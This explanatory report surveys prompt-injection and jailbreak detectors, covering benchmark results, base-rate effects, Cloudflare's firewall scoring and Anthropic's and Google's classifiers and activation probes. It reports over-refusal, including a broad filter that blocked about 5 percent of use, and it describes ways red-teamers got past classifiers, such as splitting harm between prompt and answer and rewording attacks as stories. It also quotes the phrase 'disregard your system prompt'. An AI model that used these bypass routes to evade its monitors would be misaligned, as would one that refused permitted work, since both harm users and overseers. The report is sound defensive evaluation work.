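The benchmark contains 40,479 distinct English prompts and is meant for detectors that screen a model's inputs and block whatever they classify as an injection. Shire and Kim trained three detectors on part of it: a simple model that counts words and word pairs, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They also tested four ready-made detectors without further training. Each detector scores an input and flags it if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5.

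An ordinary test set of 3,918 prompts resembles the training data. Five stress sets cover harmless prompts about security, attacks with disguised characters, specialist subjects, unusual formats and a balanced mix of attack types.

On the ordinary test set, the DeBERTa detector scored 0.988 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. High precision is easy to reach on this set because 53 percent of its prompts are attacks. The detector flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless prompts.

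The detector did much worse on harmless prompts that mentioned security, system prompts or similar topics. Shire and Kim selected 872 of these from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, and the detector flagged 31.4 percent. It also flagged 48.1 percent of 600 harmless prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble attacks.

Shire and Kim trained each of their three detectors five times and tried the whole range of thresholds, but no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10 percent of the 872 external prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-positive rate was 22.6 percent for DeBERTa, 24.1 percent for the word-count model and 27.7 percent for DistilBERT. In one DeBERTa training run, about a third of the harmless security prompts scored above 0.9, far from the boundary.

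The ready-made detectors had a different balance between detection and false alarms. ProtectAI's detector, a widely used free model, met the target for false alarms but missed the one for detection. At its default threshold, it flagged only 8.3 percent of the external prompts, though its F1 on the ordinary test set was 0.90.

Vocabulary explains at least some of the false alarms. The word-count model gives a lot of weight to words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "system". It assigned an attack probability of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Pattern rules have the same weakness. A rule-based detector that Shire and Kim included for comparison caught 3.5 percent of the attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 22.9 percent of the harmless security prompts.

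The usual remedy is to add such prompts to the training data, labelled as harmless. Shire and Kim added 419 of them. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1 to 0.1 percent on prompts the researchers had written, but only from 31.4 to 31.0 percent on external prompts. The added examples resembled the researchers' prompts but not the external ones, so a developer who tested only on prompts written in-house would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

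None of these rates is an estimate of how often the detectors would be wrong in use. Shire and Kim call the external set a stress set and say that an estimate would require knowing how much of an application's traffic resembles it. Suppose 5 percent of a company's harmless prompts resembled the external set and the rest resembled the ordinary test set. DeBERTa's false-positive rate would then be 2.75 percent instead of 1.2 percent, so the company would get more than twice as many false alerts. The share of prompts resembling the external set would probably be higher for an assistant used by a security team and lower for one that books travel.

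The same detector can also produce mainly false alarms on one subject and mainly missed attacks on another. At a threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT and the word-count model each flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, although DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs. On programming text, DistilBERT raised few false alarms but caught only 43.5 percent of the attacks.

### How much recall is left when false alarms are rare

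An organisation can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *PromptShield*. They considered a detector that might screen every request to a model provider, including ordinary chatbot questions, and doubted that any provider would accept one that blocks 3 percent of harmless requests.

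They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples from public datasets. They tested it on about 24,000 examples from other datasets, using thresholds chosen to produce four false-positive rates. The first two columns of the table give their results. The other columns show what the formula gives for a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Attacks caught | False alerts | Precision |
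|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

At the strictest threshold, about half of the alerts would be correct, but the detector would miss more than half of the attacks. Even this result is somewhat favourable because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for the test, though they advise others to use separate data. The last row is also uncertain because it is based on at most 12 false alarms (0.05 percent of 24,000 examples).

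Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every attack above every harmless item has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to precision.

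AUROC counts thresholds that nobody would use. In the PromptShield tests, PromptGuard, an earlier detector from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.765 for another detector, InjecGuard. But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, PromptGuard caught only 12.8 percent of the attacks, while InjecGuard caught 20.4 percent. PromptGuard's recall fell to 9.4 percent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and to 1.5 percent at 0.05 percent. On its own data, Meta had reported a recall of 71 percent for PromptGuard at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

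Meta has since released Prompt Guard 2, and later studies disagree widely about how well it works. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that the larger version caught 69.4 percent of the injections in one set of tool outputs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, measured a recall of 1.2 percent at the same false-positive rate.

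The test sets probably account for most of this gap. Lan and colleagues pooled 47,611 examples, 88 percent of them attacks. Most of the attacks come from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and code. Prompt Guard 2 had a recall of only 10.4 percent on BIPIA in Liu's test. Nearly all the harmless examples come from PIDS-Bench, so the threshold depended on how the detector scored that benchmark's harmless prompts, while recall depended mostly on BIPIA's attacks. Lan and colleagues warn that the pooled results don't describe natural traffic.

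Larger models also had trouble on this mixture. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, had the highest AUROC of the models tested (0.897) but caught only 8.4 percent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it caught 83 percent and flagged 13 percent of the harmless examples. Jev, a commercial model trained to give reliable probabilities, caught the most attacks at the 1 percent rate, 12.5 percent. Lan and colleagues conclude that under these conditions, none of the detectors could be left to block inputs on its own at a low false-positive rate.

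### Tool outputs are a different kind of text

Most of the tests so far use prompts or documents, but a detector that protects an agent reads whatever the tools return, such as database records, lists and short confirmations. Liu tested 15 detectors on such output.

Liu first needed tool outputs that were certainly harmless. AgentDojo, a benchmark also used to test CaMeL, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran these calls without a language model or any attack, which produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. Much the same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service agents for a shop and an airline.

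The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns give the percentage of harmless AgentDojo outputs that each flagged at its default threshold, and the percentage of tasks in which it flagged at least one. The other columns give percent recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks affected | AgentDojo recall | τ-bench recall | BIPIA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
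| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

Some false alarms flag obviously harmless text. PIGuard gave an attack score of 1.00 to a tool's message that a password had been updated. A system that dropped every flagged output would block this routine confirmation, and the user's task would fail.

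ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench. It flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of business emails, but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9 percent of τ-bench outputs. A team that had tested the detector only on email would have underestimated its false-positive rate on AgentDojo outputs by a factor of 25.

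Training data may explain the differences in recall, at least for the detectors whose developers have published it. PIGuard excels on the BIPIA benchmark, and its training data includes 1,116 BIPIA examples. Liu tested it only on BIPIA attacks that weren't among those examples, but they come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document. Training on the attack instructions alone didn't help. PIGuard's developers had also trained it on 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1 percent of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8 percent of those containing one of the other nine.

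Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no text from either benchmark, but the datasets do contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. This suggests that a detector works best on text with the same form as its training data, so buyers have reason to ask what that data looked like. However, developers have published enough training data to check this for only two of the 15 detectors.

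The detectors' rankings were more consistent between benchmarks for false-positive rate than for recall. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.67 for false-positive rate and 0.28 for recall. Between AgentDojo and BIPIA, the correlation for recall was 0.01.

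Small changes in presentation also affected the false-positive rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at its default threshold fell from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, while its recall stayed almost the same. But when the threshold was set to give a false-positive rate of 1 percent, recall was still only 3 percent.

Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real tool outputs are messier. The attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, so an attacker who adapted to the detector would probably do better. Liu also picked each 1 percent threshold on the harmless outputs used in the test, which favours the detectors. Finding zero false alarms in 339 outputs is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.9 percent, which would be far too high for good precision if only one output in a thousand carried an attack.

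### When the position gives the answer away

A test can also be too easy because its attacks differ from its harmless examples in some way unrelated to the attack. Kale and Vishwanath found this problem in the usual evaluation of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state.

In that evaluation, researchers run an agent on tasks with planted instructions and record the model's internal state just before each action. Steps at which the agent has just read an injection count as attacks, and the other steps of the same runs count as harmless. But injections in AgentDojo tend to arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer, so a probe can score well by learning timing and text length.

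To test this, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that had no access to the model. It used seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text length. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the real probes' 0.97 to 1.00. With only the position numbers, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86.

They then built harder comparisons. Suppose an agent opens a bill that contains a planted instruction to send money elsewhere. The matching "clean twin" is the same step of the same task with no injection in the bill. A "look-alike" contains a harmless notice about a meeting, formatted like the injection. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 for separating attacks from their clean twins.

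The real probes did better than that, so they had learned something about the injections, but they raised many false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins, look-alikes and some other examples to the training data and kept the same type of classifier. Across six open models, the share flagged at the default threshold fell from 41–80 percent to 4–27 percent for clean twins, and from 92–98 percent to 3–16 percent for look-alikes. The test tasks were new, but they came from applications in the training data.

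The improved probe was still too inaccurate to use for blocking at that threshold. In a projection with a million tool outputs, 10,000 of them attacks, it would flag 74,000, compared with 315,000 for a probe trained in the usual way. Even if both caught every attack, their precision would be only about 14 and 3 percent, respectively. Ordinary requests caused many of the remaining errors. The improved probe flagged a median of 33 percent of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, which are common in real mailboxes.

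The training methods differed much less at a stricter threshold. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1 percent of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In those applications, the improved probe caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the same classifier without the added data caught 91 percent.

In applications the probes had never seen, the result depended on how the threshold was set. When Kale and Vishwanath set it using the new application's normal traffic, the improved probe caught 74 percent of these attacks and the usual one caught 87 percent. The matched examples clearly reduce false alarms at the default threshold, but they don't guarantee better detection in a new product.

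### Which detector is best depends on the test

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several types of detector on the same 694 prompts and found that no type performed best on all three outside test sets.

In Akinrele and Gowda's tests on a broad mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions, the best detector depended on how many false alarms a user would accept. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model had the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, by a small margin. But when they limited the false-positive rate to 1 percent, DeBERTa caught 33.7 percent of the attacks, while a combination of another language model and hand-written rules caught 45.6 percent.

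A plain word-count model had the best overall score, ahead of the language models, on a set whose harmless prompts contain typical attack words. This seems to conflict with PIDS-Bench, where word counts led to many false alarms. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that attacks in their set use distinctive wording that makes them easy to recognise. The set also has only 339 harmless prompts, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent means about three false alarms.

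They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made security toolkit that uses the ProtectAI v2 model. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught none of the attacks in the set with misleading harmless prompts. On a larger set of conventional injections, it had the highest recall of the detectors compared at that rate, so the two results, quoted separately, could support opposite decisions about using it.

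Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found similar problems with detectors that review an agent's whole record of tool calls after a session. In the eleven published evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

In one paper's tests, a detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a base rate of 2 percent, its precision was 7.6 percent, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. With the detector, threshold and base rate unchanged, varying the proportion of difficult harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9 and 11.7 percent. The ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate (T/F) ranged from about 2 to about 6.5.

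Performance fell further when detectors were tested on a different benchmark. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark of agent sessions had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than chance. One of these designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. A language-model judge that they hadn't trained on either benchmark did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930. But if the judge used an open model, its precision at a base rate of 2 percent would be only 9.6 percent.

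### What an accuracy figure has to state

An organisation can use a figure to decide where to place a detector only if the figure comes with the traffic source, the base rate, the threshold, and the recall at that threshold.

A false-positive rate measured at one observation point may be wrong by an order of magnitude at another, because each point receives different text. The source of a detector's training data also matters, since the detector may do well on a benchmark only because the benchmark resembles that data.

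Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the base rate, which is the share of items that are attacks. If a vendor reports 95 percent precision on a test in which half of the items are attacks, the detector raised 19 true alarms for every false one. With the same error rates and one attack in a thousand items, precision would be less than 2 percent. Readers can't make this conversion, or tell what the reported figure means, unless they know the test's base rate.

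The tester should fix the threshold before the test, using separate data. Otherwise the figure describes a setting that a customer couldn't find in advance. A test with only a few hundred harmless examples can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, even though the higher rate would produce five times as many false alerts.

Organisations can estimate a detector's false-positive rate on their own traffic by running it without blocking anything. The share of items it flags is pT + (1 − p)F, which is almost equal to the false-positive rate F when attacks are rare. If one item in a thousand is an attack, attacks add at most 0.1 percentage points to that share. Nobody has to label the whole sample, so a test on tens of thousands of items is practical. Anthropic's test was about this size, with 10,000 real tool calls.

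Recall is harder to measure because real attacks are scarce. An organisation can plant known attacks in copies of its own documents and tool outputs, much as Liu did, and count how many the detector catches at the threshold it intends to use. This will overestimate recall if real attackers adapt, but it does test the detector on the organisation's own kind of text.

A low false-positive rate doesn't show that a detector catches attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2 percent of the business emails in Liu's test, but on BIPIA, which includes injections planted in emails, it caught just 0.7 percent of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

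## Should the check read the prompt alone, or the prompt and the answer together?

Most of the detectors in those tests read a piece of text before the model has answered it. Stopping an attack at this point takes the least computation, and a company can do it without help from the model's developer. But the detector has to predict what the model will do with the text. A check that also reads the answer can assess what the model did, although it takes more computation and comes later.

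### A semantic score in the firewall

The reasons for checking prompts at the edge or gateway are partly organisational. In a large company, different teams build applications on different models, and each team adds its own safeguards. Rick Radinger, an architect at the web hosting company Newfold Digital, expects this to leave gaps, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026). A single check in front of every application covers those whose developers forgot to add safeguards. It also keeps working when a team switches models, and it stops an attack before the model uses any computation on it.

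Cloudflare runs a network that companies place in front of their websites, and it sells such a check as an addition to its web application firewall. Its account of the benefits is therefore a seller's account, but Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* is useful because it shows how a judgement about meaning can become part of a firewall rule:

1. The system identifies which of a company's web addresses lead to a language model. It does this partly from their speed, since most take more than a second to respond and 80 percent send data at less than 4 kilobytes per second. It filters out other slow services, such as QR code generators.
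2. It finds the prompt inside each incoming request.
3. Several models examine the prompt in parallel for personal data, unsafe topics and attempts at injection or jailbreaking.
4. The system attaches the results to the request as fields. One field is an injection score from 1 to 99, where a low number means that an attack is likely and anything below 20 counts as an attack.
5. The company's firewall rules use these fields like any others. For example, a rule can block requests to the customer chatbot that score below 20.

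The last step, a rule-based control that acts on a semantic estimate, can combine that estimate with other information. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* suggests a rule that blocks requests that score below 30 only if the firewall's separate bot score also points to an automated sender. The firewall may also have a record of the same IP address probing the login page a minute earlier. Placing the control at the edge therefore has an advantage, because a classifier that reads only the text has no such record.

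Cloudflare advises customers to begin with a rule that only logs, read the prompts it catches, adjust the threshold and then start blocking. That order makes sense because false-positive rates vary so much between kinds of text. But the page describes its thresholds in phrases such as "good balance for most applications" and gives no recall or false-positive rate for any of them, so customers have to measure both.

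Companies also have to find out which requests get a score. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, a product page updated in August 2026, the system scans only incoming requests in JSON, a common data format. Requests it doesn't score get the value 100, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. A rule that blocks scores below 20 therefore lets every unscored request through, and a company needs another rule to block them. When the system can't locate the prompt, it scans the whole request, so a customer's name in an unrelated field could set off the detector for personal data.

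Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists only fields that describe the prompt, although a separate Cloudflare feature can log sensitive data in responses. But Omdia analyst Rik Turner told TechTarget that LLM firewalls typically have three layers, which check the user's prompt, the data that a search retrieves and the model's answer.

### How much does the prompt reveal?

A check in front of the application doesn't receive the supplier's email. Even a check that receives the complete prompt has to predict the answer, and different models answer the same prompt differently.

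Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much this matters. They sent 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A language model then judged whether each of the 41,944 usable answers complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of its verdicts. One agreed with 95 percent of them and the other with 93 percent.

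Fifty-three percent of the prompts were labelled malicious in their source datasets, but only 509 prompts, or 8.5 percent, drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models. Of these, 159 worked on exactly one model and 18 worked on all seven. If a filter had blocked every prompt labelled malicious, most of the exchanges it stopped would have ended harmlessly.

Part of this gap comes from comparing two definitions of "malicious". In two of the four datasets, it means that the prompt is an injection, not that it requests harmful content. The models were also fairly small, and the conversations had only one turn.

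A refused jailbreak is useful evidence, like the failed tool calls that David C wants logged, and checking the prompt alone is a reasonable way to count jailbreak attempts. The check is a weaker basis for blocking, because the model would have handled many of the blocked prompts safely, and some came from people with legitimate questions.

Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their answers, then tested them with and without the answers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of exchanges that were harmful.

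| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, with answer | Precision, prompt only | Precision, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 47% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 46% | 61% |
| WildGuard | 0.38 | 0.69 | 49% | 58% |
| LAYA | 0.51 | 0.71 | 48% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 7% | 75% |

All five classifiers did better when they read the answer along with the prompt. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, though, because they had been trained on complete exchanges and the prompt-only test removed the answers. This mismatch probably caused Llama Guard's collapse. A classifier trained on prompts alone might have done better, but the researchers didn't train one.

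Even when a check reads the answer too, most of its alerts can still be false if harmful exchanges are rare. Llama Guard caught 88 percent of the harmful exchanges when it read both the prompt and the answer, but if one exchange in a thousand were harmful, only about 7 percent of its alerts would be correct.

Given only the first 30 percent of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95 percent of their AUPRC on full answers, although none had trained on partial answers. A monitor could therefore check the answer while the model writes it and stop the model early. The user might receive some harmful text before the stop, unless the system held back the beginning until the first check was complete. Mishra and colleagues didn't run such a monitor from start to finish, so they have no figures for how much harmful text would reach the user.

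### Anthropic's first pair of classifiers

Anthropic has tried both approaches on its own models, and its papers explain why it switched from one to the other. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic itself.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer to try to stop universal jailbreaks. These are methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

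The "constitution" in the title is a plain-English list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it may explain school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training wrote sample prompts and answers for each category. To vary the samples, the researchers then translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreak techniques. If the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data.

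The input classifier read the whole prompt. The output classifier read only the answer, and after each token it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

In a red-teaming exercise, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

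A later version, built on a smaller model, was practical to deploy. In automated tests, it raised the system's refusal rate for jailbreak attempts from 14 percent to more than 95 percent. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The red-team result came from the earlier version, so these modest increases don't apply to it.

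One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. An inline check works only if the surrounding software stops the answer in time.

### When each half looks harmless

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported attacks that got past both classifiers. In some, the harmful request became recognisable only once the model began to answer. In others, the answer looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the prompt.

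Such attacks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent on a difficult science test, but one attack lowered its score to 32 percent and another to 49 percent. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a method that weakens the model less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced their separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads a model's answer together with the prompt that produced it. It checks the prompt first, then reads the answer in small batches as the model writes. They used their existing input classifier for this, with no special training. The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

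Red-teamers then tried to get both systems to answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate per query was a little under half the old pair's.

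Two discoveries are weak evidence that the exchange classifier is less vulnerable. If the systems were equally vulnerable and the 15 discoveries fell at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The queries also aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while developing a single attack.

The old output classifier was smaller than the exchange classifier, so the improvement may partly reflect size. The old pair also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rather than Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

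Two later systems that also read whole exchanges had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries and one in 198,000. Adding these brings the total for exchange classifiers to 8 in 993,000, and chance alone would produce a result this favourable only about 4 or 5 percent of the time. By then, Anthropic had also changed the underlying models, the rewards and half of the questions. The counts are consistent with a benefit from reading the prompt and answer together, but they can't separate that benefit from the effects of the other changes.

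A better argument for the exchange classifier is that it has information the other two lack. If the same answer is harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, no classifier that reads only the answer can tell the two cases apart. Yang's identical commands for retrieving a password posed the same problem.

### How an activation probe works

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues turned to activation probes, which combine the protected model's activations into a score.

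Let ψ_t be the list of activations at token t, taken from every layer of the model. The probe has a weight for each number in the list, together written W, and a constant b. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds everything up:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The sigmoid function turns this score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a score of 3 gives about 95 percent. Training finds values of W and b that give high scores to harmful exchanges and low scores to harmless ones.

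A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, and one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

average score at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

The average becomes high only when the evidence lasts for several tokens. In use, the system replaces the window with a moving average that mixes each new score with the previous average, so it only has to store one number.

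Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph that also appears in harmless exchanges, and ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues weight each position in proportion to e raised to its average score, so positions that look harmless count for little. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and react when the text becomes harmful. The weighting also heavily penalises confident alarms in harmless exchanges.

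A probe takes very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4 percent of the attacks got past the probe, almost as few as got past a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

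Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests this is because internal states are harder for an attacker to manipulate and a probe can detect things an external classifier can't. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They trained monitors to determine whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer. Some read the model's internal state from the original conversation. Others read the state the same model produced when it processed an altered copy, for example with all the messages merged into one.

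The original state was consistently better, but only slightly. Across four models, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, at most 0.014 above that of the best altered copy. The gap was often larger on cases where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour. All the monitors relied on the model's internals, so the study doesn't show that an ordinary text classifier would do as well. Its tasks were also choices between two answers and had little in common with weapons questions. Still, it suggests that a second reading can recover most of what the original computation contains. If so, the clearest advantage of a probe is that it reuses computation the model has already done.

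### What the combined system achieved

The final system is a cascade. A probe that uses little compute monitors every exchange while the model writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, an exchange classifier built on Haiku 4.5, which uses more compute, also reads the suspicious exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55 percent and the classifier at 45 percent.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Cost is relative to the original pair.

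| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone, partly because of newer models and better engineering. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

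The refusal figure comes from December 2025, when the system scored a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05 percent of that traffic. Some of those refusals may have been of real attacks, so the false-positive rate was no higher than about 0.05 percent. Few of the detectors in the earlier tests came close to that rate. But the test didn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed in the same traffic.

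Anthropic calls the new refusal rate an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair of classifiers refused only 0.073 percent, and the improvement on that baseline is about a third. The plain exchange classifier refused less than the final system, whose main achievement was to use less compute while keeping refusals low.

A low refusal rate also depends on how much the operator wants to block. Anthropic deliberately started with a broad filter for its later model Fable 5, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. When the safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the share of use that fell back to the older model at about 5 percent, a hundred times the earlier refusal rate. Requests about biology, cybersecurity and the development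 of advanced AI models triggered the fallback. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company wants fewer false alarms but intends to keep its strict approach.

Anthropic has since added a check that reads the whole conversation after each answer. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. The serving system still holds the model's computations for the earlier text, so the assessment requires only a few more tokens. On Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

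These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may have missed attacks. A false-positive rate of 1 percent would also be too high for blocking conversations when harmful ones are rare. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that Anthropic uses the assessments only for monitoring and offline review.

### Where the probes for Gemini failed

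Google DeepMind published a study of probes in the same month as Anthropic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal state while it processes the prompt and ignore the answer, so they are prompt-only checks even though they have access to the model's internals.

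Cybersecurity is hard for such a check because a request to find weaknesses in a program can be worded nearly the same way whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds of text, including attacks buried in huge codebases and attacks that developed gradually over several turns. The table shows the percentage of attacks each check missed and the percentage of harmless texts it flagged. The harmless conversations were about security and resembled the attacks.

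| Check | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

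The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. In a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a one-sentence harmful request hardly affects the average, so the probe missed almost every attack. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but the many harmless tokens together still outweighed the attack.

Taking the highest moving average solves this problem but causes false alarms, because a long text offers many more chances for a high score by accident. This probe flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, a probe that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It worked well on long prompts, although it missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. It also missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, about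 twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed as a judge.

The balance between the columns depends partly on how the researchers set the thresholds. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

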